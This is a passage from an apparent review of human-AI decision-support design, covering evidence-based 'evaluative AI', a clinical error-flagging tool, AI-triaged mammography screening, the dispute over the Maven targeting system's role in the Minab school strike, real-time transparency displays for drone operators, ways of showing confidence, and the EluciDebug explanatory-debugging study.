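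His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three most likely of seven possible conditions. If a doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool shows that the lesion's colour, scarring, position on the back and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine melanoma in the same way. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. Tools that give reasons for their own recommendation rarely provide such evidence.

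The machine still has some influence under this design. Narrowing seven conditions to three is already part of the choice, and a doctor may never examine the four that the tool plays down. Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting an answer. He intends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where someone is accountable and has time to think.

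Tests of the idea have had mixed results. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that people made more accurate decisions when given evidence for and against a hypothesis than when given recommendations. They also relied less on the AI, but were slightly more likely to reject good advice.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 participants judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. The AI was right 70% of the time. They found no significant difference in accuracy, but people who got recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, while those who got evidence alone kept about the same standard as those with no AI. Knowing more about the task did not protect participants from this shift, though they were members of the public, so the result may not carry over to professionals.

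Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias because a comparison of accuracy would miss it. Whether it does harm depends on the task. Unaided participants leaned heavily towards answering "no", so a push towards "yes" changed the mix of errors without increasing their number. For a forensic analyst matching suspects, the extra false matches could be much worse than the misses they replaced. Decisions also took longer with the evidence-only design, averaging 48.5 seconds against 28.9 with a plain recommendation. The design seems to keep people's judgement more independent, but it is not clear that this makes them more accurate.

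### Flagging only likely errors

A tool can also check a person's work, staying silent unless it finds a problem. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built one called AI Consult. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe how a language model reads the patient's record in the background each time the clinician finishes an important field. A green tick means the model found no problems. A yellow bell marks an advisory note that the clinician may open. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must read before continuing, although the decision remains theirs.

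The study compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. These figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits.

The joint-accuracy formula also applies here with the roles reversed, since the AI is now correcting or spoiling the clinician's answers. Clinicians are right about two-thirds of the time, so the AI improves accuracy if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than about twice the share of right answers it spoils. A person checking an excellent tool has to reach a much higher ratio.

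An earlier version of the tool gave feedback only when clinicians asked for it, and they used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change it. With the final version, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid the errors.

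Korom and colleagues work for Penda and for OpenAI, which made the model, so they had an interest in the result. Afterwards, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, which was not a significant difference. The study had no group in which the AI decided alone.

### Sorting by risk in the Swedish mammography trial

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to this procedure or to one supported by AI. The AI assessed the risk of cancer from each mammogram. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists,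 but it never cleared a woman by itself.

Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. In interim results, the radiologists' reading workload had fallen by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

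The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's aim of showing that AI support was at most 20% worse. The difference could be due to chance, so the trial does not establish the 12% reduction that ecancer reports.

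The raw counts are also a reason for some caution. Screening caught 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group (338 against 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Some of the additional cancers might have appeared only after the two years, or never have caused symptoms. Later screening rounds should help to show which.

Even so, this trial of real patients is some of the best evidence for any of the five designs. It shows that screening programs can drop the second reader for many mammograms without a measurable loss. The trial cannot separate the effect of the sorting from that of the marks. Because it had no group that the AI screened alone, it also does not show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the trial used a single AI system and one type of mammography machine.

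### The dispute over Maven

There is much less public evidence about military systems. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that the US military's AI targeting system, Maven, had recommended the site as a target.

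The AI's role in the strike has not been established. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review. Officials involved in the review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed, so the headline is stronger than the account supports. Palantir, which makes Maven's software, says there is no evidence that it was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). EconoTimes quotes the retired general David Petraeus as believing that a human made the final decision.

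Within a month of the strike on a school in Iran, a Ukrainian drone developer was describing it as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, as Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. The military opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it had yet to release the results, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that it still had not released them by late November.

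The possible causes have different remedies. If an analyst had good information but deferred to the system, a design in which analysts give their own judgement first might have helped. If the analyst and the system both relied on the same outdated images, they would probably have made the same mistake under any of the five designs. If there were too few analysts for the number of targets, the remedy is more staff or fewer strikes. Petraeus's belief doesn't settle the matter, because a human can make the final decision without any real chance of noticing the error.

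US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). An added AI check can catch outdated information only if it has access to newer information.

### When the AI should decide alone

If people make a tool's answers less accurate by checking them, the simplest remedy is to stop asking for checks. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested when this makes sense by having people judge whether statements taken from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, but the AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, could not.

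The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time, and people without it were right 68.9% of the time. People who saw the AI's estimate for every statement reached 72.3%, slightly below the AI alone. The best design let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and gave people the rest along with its estimates, which raised accuracy to 74.9%. Accuracy was almost the same, 74.7%, when people didn't see those estimates. Almost all of the gain therefore came from dividing the statements between people and the AI rather than having both work on the same ones.

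The threshold explains why, since it applies to each kind of case separately. When the AI's confidence is 95% and matches its accuracy, a person needs a ratio of 19 to improve on it, but at 60% they need only 1.5. When the AI rated a statement as equally likely to be true or false, people got 62% right, clearly better than chance. When the AI was confident, people did worse than if they had followed it, mainly because they were too sure of their own information.

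The meta-analyses also support dividing the work between people and AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found better joint results where each handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too. The share of work worth giving to people shrinks as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, and found that the best division still left some statements to people but was barely more accurate than the AI alone.

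One reply is that average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on unusual cases. Suppose an agent is right on 99% of ordinary invoices but only 60% of unusual ones, which make up one in twenty. Its overall accuracy is 97%, and a manager who checked every invoice would need a ratio of about 33, compared with 1.5 for one who checked only the unusual invoices. People may also have information that the AI lacks. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists improved when they saw the patient's history, which the AI did not have.

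This is a good argument for sending unusual cases to people, but not for having people check everything. Sending unusual cases to people also depends on recognising them, and an agent may be confident about a forged invoice because it looks ordinary. A designer can partly guard against this by having people review a random sample of the cases the agent decided alone, and by giving the agent the missing context where possible.

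The accountability argument for human decisions does not depend on accuracy. A rejected job applicant may reasonably want a person who can give reasons, hear an objection and change the outcome. Agarwal and colleagues accept that society may prefer people to make final decisions even in fact-checking. In their experiment, leaving those decisions to people lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Such a loss may be acceptable for a job application but is harder to defend for a cancer diagnosis. But Gommers told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing radiologists, since at least one still read every mammogram.

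Accountability still requires some control over the result. A manager who approves 500 invoices an hour on the agent's advice can take the blame for a mistake but could hardly have prevented it. The manager would have more influence over errors, while making far fewer individual decisions, by deciding which invoices the agent may pay alone, reviewing a sample of them and handling suppliers' complaints.

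## Showing operators what the system is doing while it works

Operators can correct a system in time only if they know what it is doing and what it is about to do. Design guidelines treat giving operators this information separately from explaining afterwards why the system acted as it did.

### Why display transparency is separate from explanation

Display transparency is real-time information about what a system perceives, is doing and will do next. An explanation is an account of why the system produced an output, usually given afterward. In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley describes transparency as current and forward-looking, and explanation as mainly backward-looking. The National Academies committee she chaired made the same distinction in 2022.

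The main reason for the distinction is how much time the operator has. A driver whose car is not slowing for a red light has about two seconds, which is enough to notice that the light is missing from the car's display but not to read how the car recognises lights. Reading that explanation later can still correct the driver's mental model, so that they watch more closely at similar junctions. The Academies therefore expect explanations in fast-moving work to improve mainly later decisions, while the live display supports the decision at hand. A manager with an afternoon to review an invoice can use both the display and the explanation before deciding.

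Operators have a greater need for live information when a system learns. In a talk in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, Endsley (2019) pointed out that such systems may change every month, week or even day. A live display can show what the current version is doing even if the operator's mental model is out of date.

Endsley separates transparency from explanation by time, but the two overlap because Endsley's list of questions for a live display includes why the system is doing what it is doing. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, separates them by function instead: transparency discloses information and explanation clarifies it. Endsley's distinction is more useful for laying out a screen because it implies that a reason can go on the live display if the operator can take it in at a glance, such as "avoiding fog" beside a route.

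### What the display should contain

*Ironies of artificial intelligence* sorts what operators need to know into three groups: the task, the agent, and the teamwork between person and machine. The table applies these groups to a hypothetical operator who supervises three search drones with the help of a planning program.

| Group | What the operator needs to know | On the drone display |
|---|---|---|
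| Task | What the system has perceived, how it interprets this and what it expects to happen | A missing boat's last known position and the area it may have drifted into |
| Agent | Its mode and goals, how well it is doing, what it will do next and whether it can handle the conditions | Drone 1 is searching the harbour, and fog is degrading its camera |
| Teamwork | Who is doing what, and how each one's work affects the other's | The planner is routing drones 1 and 2 while the operator flies drone 3 by hand |

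Endsley also wants the display to show the source and reliability of the information and the system's confidence in its assessments. The Academies add that operators benefit from seeing which data the system has considered. If the planner's list of inputs has no weather report, the operator can suspect that the route is bad before any drone flies it.

### One plan at three levels

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed a model that military researchers now commonly use to design such displays. The model adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to describe what an operator should see about an intelligent agent. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it has considered, and level 3 adds the outcomes it expects and how uncertain they are.

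Suppose the missing boat calls for help, and the planner proposes sending the northern drone even though the southern one is closer. Several of the display techniques that Chen and colleagues collected for this kind of planner would suit this case.

At level 1, a dashed line on the map runs from the northern drone to the boat and turns solid once the operator approves the plan. Gauges show each drone's fuel and speed against its limits.

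At level 2, the size of each drone's icon shows how soon it could arrive, and a faded icon marks a drone that is poorly equipped for the job. The southern drone's icon is large, but it is faded because the drone has no infrared camera, so the operator can quickly see why the planner didn't choose that drone. A row of blocks shows how much fuel the trip would use. Blocks turn red if the plan would take the drone below the level at which it must refuel.

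At level 3, a timeline shows how long the search should take. A band around the route widens where the path is less certain, and a yellow warning mark beside the weather report shows that it is three hours old. An operator who has just heard a radio report of thick fog can now see that the plan relies on older information.

In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues don't require the levels of information in a display to build on each other in the same way. They suggest that in an emergency the operator may need only the proposed action and its likely result, without the reasoning.

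They also don't expect transparency to always increase trust, since a display that reveals an unreliable planner should reduce it. Many experiments still report higher trust as a benefit. A better measure is whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice.

### Mercado's experiment

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) used that measure to test the model. Participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle on military missions. For each mission, a simulated agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, made Plan A the wrong choice.

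The basic display showed only the plans. Another version added the agent's reasoning, both as text and as a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest version also showed uncertainty by making wedges and vehicle icons transparent and adding statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

Adding reasoning to the basic display raised correct acceptance of the agent's plan by 11 percentage points and correct rejection by 12. Adding uncertainty as well raised them by a further 2 and 14 points. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives the rates for the two fuller displays, and the basic display's rates can be worked out from these. The last column weights the acceptance and rejection rates to reflect that five of every eight plans were right and three were wrong.

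| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| With reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| With reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Always choosing Plan A would have been right 62.5% of the time, so participants did better than the agent whichever display they used. Their response times and workload did not increase when the display showed more information.

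However, this agent was wrong unusually often, and participants had the information that exposed its errors. If people kept the same rates with an agent that was right 90% of the time, they would make 88% of decisions correctly with the fullest display and 74% with the basic one. Even with the fullest display, they would do slightly worse than if they always followed the agent. These figures are rough, because people would probably accept more advice from a better agent.

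The experiment also didn't test all of level 3. Its fullest display added information about uncertainty but not a separate forecast of what each plan would achieve, which some later studies included. All the information shown about the agent's reasoning was accurate, which a designer cannot guarantee for a real system.

### What later experiments and reviews found

Other early experiments supported Mercado and colleagues' findings about reasoning more than their findings about uncertainty. Bhaskara reviewed five studies and found that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding more information sometimes reversed the gain. In one of these studies, by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy with an agent that suggested route changes. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, but this improvement disappeared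 when it also gave the age of the report. Wright and colleagues thought the age had created ambiguity, which is plausible because participants had to judge whether an hour-old fog report still mattered.

Selkowitz and colleagues measured situation awareness by pausing a simulation and questioning participants about a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. When the display showed the robot's predicted outcomes, participants understood its reasoning better and were better able to predict what would happen. Participants whose display also showed uncertainty did not score significantly better than those with simpler displays.

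Reviews that pool more studies are mostly favourable to transparency. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens summarised a 2022 review in which he and his colleagues examined 15 studies. Transparency made automation failures less harmful in 12 of the studies and more harmful in none. He called transparency one of the great successes of the field and asked whether it might be "a free lunch". The count of studies shows that the direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but it doesn't measure the size of the benefit.

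*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 controlled experiments. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an experimental paper, cites that review and a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their perceived workload.

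In a 2023 University of Toronto publication, Rajabiyazdi reported a meta-analysis of ten studies from which she could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This doesn't show that transparency has no effect, and it doesn't directly contradict Wickens, because he counted effects on what happens when automation fails. But it is a reason not to treat "more transparency" as a single remedy with a known benefit. The Academies found that the information on the displays varied widely from study to study, so an average across them is a poor guide to any one design.

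*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* shows how a display can help operators and still leave the system's errors undetected. In the study, 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing between two vehicles with advice from a system that was right 75% of the time. A fuller display showed how the system had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account. If the system had left out rain, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the system's graph.

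With the fuller display, participants accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster and reported less workload. They did not reject any more of the wrong advice, although the display now contained the evidence against it. They also became more inclined to agree with the system in general. This is probably because many people saw a detailed, orderly justification and did not compare it with the map. In an earlier experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), which the paper cites, people rejected less of the wrong advice when transparency was higher.

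*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) supports the overall benefit of transparency, finding that higher transparency improved accuracy, decision time, workload, trust and usability. Feedback meant to help people calibrate their trust in the system did not improve accuracy. Verhagen's simulations suggest that the effect of transparency also depends on how closely the person and the agent have to work together, which may explain some of the variation between studies.

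Most of this evidence comes from novices and scripted agents. Studies of professionals in more realistic settings, including nuclear plant control and ship navigation, have generally found that transparency improves performance. For professionals, the benefits of transparency are therefore better established than the lumberjack effect.

### How to show confidence

Following Endsley and Jones, the Academies distinguish uncertainty about the data, what the data mean, what will happen next and whether a chosen action will work. All four can affect the drone planner at once. The image may be blurred, the shape in it may not be the boat, the boat's drift may be hard to predict and the drone may be unable to reach it. A single figure such as "70% confident" doesn't show the operator which of these to check.

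Numbers are also easy to misread. Chen and colleagues note that a rise from 95% to 99% looks small, though the same rise in odds is from 19:1 to 99:1. But changing the notation may not be enough. In experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in 2017 and 2019, people judged whether blue or orange dots dominated an image. They used an aid's advice no better when it came with a numerical rating, odds or a percentage. In a 1993 study of basketball bets, people made worse choices with numerical probabilities than with verbal ones.

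Words and ranks were not clearly better in Endsley and Kiris's tests of fighter pilots' decision aids. Graded warnings have done better in some experiments. People responded more appropriately to an alarm graded "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high" than to one with only two states. They were doing another task at the same time, so a quick cue may have been more useful to them.

There is better evidence for colour and graphics, especially when they show where the uncertainty lies. Rovira and colleagues marked each source of information green, yellow or red according to its reliability. Under heavy demands, performance fell less among people who had these marks than among people whose decision aid lacked them. Bass and colleagues found that, for judgements about air traffic, showing the range of uncertainty around an aircraft's speed and heading worked better than giving the system's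 probability estimate, even when the system also showed the logic behind the estimate. Putting too much into one graphic can make it harder to use. Chen and colleagues describe an icon that combined five kinds of evidence about risk and trust, and warn that users would struggle to remember its many combinations.

A system's confidence has no consistent effect on how quickly people decide. Selcon found in 1990 that people took longer when confidence was high. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, they took longer when it was low, and showing confidence made no difference to decision time overall.

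About half of the participants in that experiment saw whether the system was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned that these labels meant 90% and 60%. When confidence was lower, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than guessing between two vehicles, so the lower label alone was no reason to reject the advice and could help only by prompting a better check. Participants spent longer on missions with the lower label, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

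In an earlier study of aircraft icing (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), pilots who saw the system's confidence in each case were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so doing the opposite was a good strategy. A confidence rating is therefore most useful when the operator has a better option than following low-confidence advice, such as using their own judgement.

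Mercado's uncertainty statements, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed," directed operators' attention to a specific unknown without giving the chance that the plan was wrong. That may be why they helped operators reject bad plans, while general confidence labels produced no net gain.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

Some pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study always rejected low-confidence advice, even when it was correct. A system that reports less confidence than its accuracy warrants would lead such users to reject more good advice.

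An overconfident system is more dangerous. The 2024 experiment did not test this case, because its labels matched the advice's real accuracy. But participants rejected wrong advice less often when the confidence label was high, even with the fuller display. If a planner reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, its operator will expect 10 errors in 100 plans and get 30, all with a label that discourages close checking.

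Designers can reduce this risk by regularly comparing the system's stated confidence with actual results, especially after an update. They can also show facts that the operator can judge without relying on the system's estimate. For example, a planner may report high confidence in a route because its weather data is out of date, but the operator can still see that the weather report is three hours old. As the convoy experiment suggests, the age alone may confuse people, so the display should also show whether the report is too old for the task.

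### Workload, clutter and transparency outside the task

Chen and colleagues expected fuller displays to add to operators' workload because more information takes more effort to read. Most experiments have not found this increase, but Kunze and colleagues did in a 2019 study that showed drivers an automated car's uncertainty. The extra information also helped the drivers take over from the car.

Usability ratings are less consistent. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that a display was rated less usable when it showed uncertainty, though operators performed better with that information.

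Participants in these studies often had only one main task and enough time to do it, so the results do not show that operators can absorb any amount of information. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* reports an experiment in which people had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about a vehicle. The shorter limit made them less accurate and increased their workload. Higher transparency improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from time pressure.

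According to the Academies' summary, Christopher Miller (not the Miller who proposed evaluative AI) argued in 2021 that operators in demanding military work will be too overloaded to review what an AI system is doing while it works. He therefore argues that they need transparency before the task, in training, planning and briefings, or after it, in debriefings. Holder, Huang and colleagues use his term for this, "displaced transparency", in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*. The drone operator might learn before a flight that the planner cannot use radio reports, then replay its decisions afterwards to see where that mattered.

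The time-pressure experiment supports Miller's premise that hurried people get less from a system, but not the conclusion that live transparency is useless to them. Wickens recommends both live transparency and advance preparation. He also wants trainees to experience an automation failure during training, before they face one on the job. Endsley objects to relying on preparation because a learning system may have changed since the briefing.

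Training can cover limits that rarely change, such as how low sun can blind a camera, and the display can show whether the camera is blinded now. This leaves the operator less to read under pressure and fits Wickens's advice to keep live displays simple.

Endsley acknowledges that even a simple display does not help someone who is not looking at it. For someone who leaves an office agent unattended, a short record of its failures and guesses may be more useful than a live feed of every step, though the record comes too late to stop an email the agent has already sent.

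## Explanations that users can correct: the principles of explanatory debugging

A user who sees why an email sorter misfiled a message often knows how to fix it, but moving the message to another folder doesn't give the sorter the reason. In explanatory debugging, the system explains each prediction, and the user can edit the explanation to change later predictions. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues proposed the approach in *Explanatory Debugging* (2010). Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues set out its principles in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015) and tested them in a program that looks like an email client.

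In their example, an engineer named Alice gets mail from her colleague Bob. She wants messages that mention hockey in her sports folder, messages about their work in her project folder, and the rest in a folder under his name. If she moves one message about hockey, that correction doesn't show the mail sorter whether the topic or the sender mattered. The hockey season may be over before Bob has written enough messages to settle the question. If the sorter lists the words it uses, Alice can add "hockey" straight away.

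### The principles and the reasons for them

Three of the principles concern the explanation. One is that it should be sound, meaning that it describes the system truthfully. In earlier work, the group found that people controlled a learning system better the more accurately they understood it, and a simplified explanation leaves them with an inaccurate picture of it.

An explanation should also be complete, covering everything the system uses. Suppose an email sorter uses senders and words, but its explanation lists only the words. Even if that list is accurate, Alice can't see why Bob's mail keeps landing in the wrong place.

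The third principle is not to overwhelm the user, who has limited time and interest. Kulesza and colleagues suggest tying the explanation to a specific item, such as the message on the screen, and choosing a model simple enough to explain with little abstraction.

The other four principles concern corrections. Corrections should be actionable, so that the user can edit the explanation itself. People tend to ignore explanations when they see no benefit in reading them, and direct editing saves them from working out which other control would fix the problem. Corrections should be reversible because users sometimes make a system worse, and people who can undo a change experiment more and learn from it.

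The system should always honour users' corrections. In a study of learning thermostats, Yang and Newman found that people stopped giving feedback when the thermostat appeared to disregard it. Honouring every correction can be difficult because a new correction may contradict an old one, or a label may contradict what the user said about a word.

Finally, the user should see the effect of each correction, even when the effect is small. A correction that raises the sorter's confidence from 60% to 65% may not move any message to a different folder. If the interface shows only the folders, the user will reasonably conclude that the correction did nothing.

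### Where soundness and completeness conflict

A fully sound account of a complicated system can take so much effort to read that people neglect the rest of the explanation. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, found this with a music recommender. The recommender chose artists by looking at listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs by a vote among 100 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on features such as loudness and tempo. Seventeen participants each received one of four versions of the explanations on paper. They listened to up to eight recommended songs and said after each one why they thought the system had picked it.

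| Soundness and completeness | Reason given for each song | Other information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | A sample of the trees actually used | 15 similar listeners, confidence, overview of the process | Three of the four best scores for understanding |
| Both medium | One tree that approximated the 100 | 10 similar listeners, confidence | Mostly low scores |
| High soundness, low completeness | A sample of the trees actually used | 5 similar listeners | Some of the worst scores |
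| Low soundness, high completeness | A single feature, such as loudness | 15 similar listeners, confidence, overview of the process | Second-best average score, least trust |

The most demanding version worked best, and its readers thought it worth the effort. The researchers had expected the medium version to be the best compromise.

The conflict shows up in how people used the sheets. Those who saw the actual trees looked at the overview about half as often as those who saw a single feature (0.8 times against 1.4). They also expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail over twice as often as the other participants. The single-feature version was easy to read, but some people didn't believe it. One participant couldn't understand why it always used loudness and never energy or anything else.

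Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more than soundness, and that designers whose users won't read a full explanation should give up some soundness first. The study had only four or five people per version, so this is only a suggestion to test. It also suits a music recommender better than a system whose explanation the user will edit, because someone who corrects an unsound explanation may be fixing a rule that the system doesn't use. Teso, Stammer and colleagues warn in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) that such corrections waste the user's effort and teach the model nothing.

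Even complete explanations did not prevent misunderstandings. Every participant had a full list of the recommender's inputs, but each assumed at some point that it used something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice.

### How EluciDebug works

For the 2015 study, Kulesza and colleagues avoided much of this conflict by choosing a model with a short sound explanation. Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorts messages into two folders with a multinomial naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word in a message as separate evidence. For each folder *c*, the classifier multiplies the folder's share of the training messages by the probability of each word in the message:

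score(*c*) = P(*c*) × P(word 1 | *c*) × P(word 2 | *c*) × …

A word that occurs twice counts twice, and the folder with the higher score gets the message. The classifier estimates the probability of word *n* in folder *c* from the training messages:

P(*n* | *c*) = (*p* + *F*) / (sum of all *p* + sum of all *F*)

Here *F* is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages. The smoothing term *p* adds imaginary occurrences, usually one for each word. Without it, a word that had never appeared in the hockey folder would have a probability of zero, and one such word would rule out hockey for the whole message.

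EluciDebug lets the user change *p*. Suppose the classifier knows 10 words, which occur 40 times in the hockey messages, and two of those occurrences are "goalie". The probability of "goalie" in the hockey folder is (1 + 2) / (10 + 40) = 3/50 = 0.06. The user thinks the word is a much better clue and drags its hockey bar up, which raises its smoothing term from 1 to 6. The probability becomes (6 + 2) / (15 + 40) = 8/55 = 0.145.

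If "goalie" has a probability of 0.02 in the baseball folder, its probability in the hockey folder used to be 3 times as high and is now about 7 times as high. When the folders are the same size and "goalie" is the only known word in a message, the classifier's confidence in hockey rises from 75% to 88%. The other hockey words lose a little weight because the total has grown from 50 to 55.

If the smoothing terms were fixed, this correction would fade as the user labelled more messages. For example, if the hockey folder doubled to 80 word occurrences, four of them "goalie", a smoothing term of 6 would reduce the word's probability to 10/95, or 0.105. EluciDebug therefore raises the smoothing terms in proportion to the counts. The term for "goalie" becomes 12, the sum of the terms becomes 30, and the probability stays at 16/110, or 0.145.

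The user sees the same calculation in pictures. When they select a message, a panel shows its known words as a word cloud. A word's colour shows which folder it is evidence for, and its size shows how strong that evidence is, based on the ratio of the word's two probabilities. Below the cloud, a bar chart compares the sizes of the folders. The panel then shows how the two kinds of evidence combine into the final confidence. In the example, "goalie" would grow in the cloud after the user dragged its bar.

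A second panel shows two bars for every word the classifier uses, one for each folder, with a line marking the probability computed from the messages alone. The user can drag the bars, delete a word or add a new one. While they type a new word, the program shows how many messages contain it, so they can tell whether it is worth adding.

After each action, green and red arrows mark every number that has risen or fallen, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder has changed. The user can undo any number of changes to the words. To keep the display manageable, the classifier starts with only the 10 words that best separate the folders. Earlier tests found no gain in accuracy from using up to 50 words.

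### The experiment and its reversal

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Forty used the full program, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. Both groups started with five hockey and five baseball messages in the folders and 1,185 unlabelled ones. They had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

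The study measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of messages in a folder that belong there, and recall is the share of messages belonging in a folder that the classifier put there.

| Average result | Labels only | Full EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
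| F1 at the end of the session | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 gain per action | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| F1 after retraining on all words | 0.94 | 0.87 |

People who used the full program understood the classifier 52% better than the other group. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious link to the topic, which the other group seldom realised the classifier was using. Few people in either group realised that folder size also affected the predictions, even though the full program displayed it for every message. Users of the full program rated it more helpful, and the study found no evidence that it felt like more work.

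The last row of the table shows the opposite result. After the sessions, the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, and the group that had only labelled did better. That group had labelled almost four times as many messages, but it never did better than the group with the full program after equal numbers of actions. The word tools also seem to have discouraged labelling, since three people with the full program labelled nothing, while everyone in the label-only group labelled at least 56 messages.

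The reversal also weakens the original comparison. During the session, the labelling group's classifier could use only 10 words, however many messages they labelled. The other group added and removed words and ended with about 36 on average. The 10-word limit therefore probably explains part of that group's lead. The limit served the principle of not overwhelming the user, but it appears to have greatly reduced the labelling group's accuracy.

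Retraining also ignored the word corrections. A classifier trained on the 47 labels alone scored 0.87, slightly above the 0.85 that people had reached with their word corrections. The explanations may have helped people choose useful messages to label, but the experiment doesn't show that correcting words is the best way to improve accuracy when labels are plentiful. The case for correcting words is stronger when labels are scarce, as in Alice's example, because people with the full program improved their classifiers quickly within the first 10 actions. A current language model could probably tell hockey from baseball without training, but Alice would still have to tell it where she wants Bob's mail.

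### Correcting a model without readable features

Explanatory interactive learning lets users correct models that have no list of words to edit, such as a neural network that classifies photographs. It explains one prediction at a time, and the user can correct each explanation. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) introduced the approach with a method called CAIPI.

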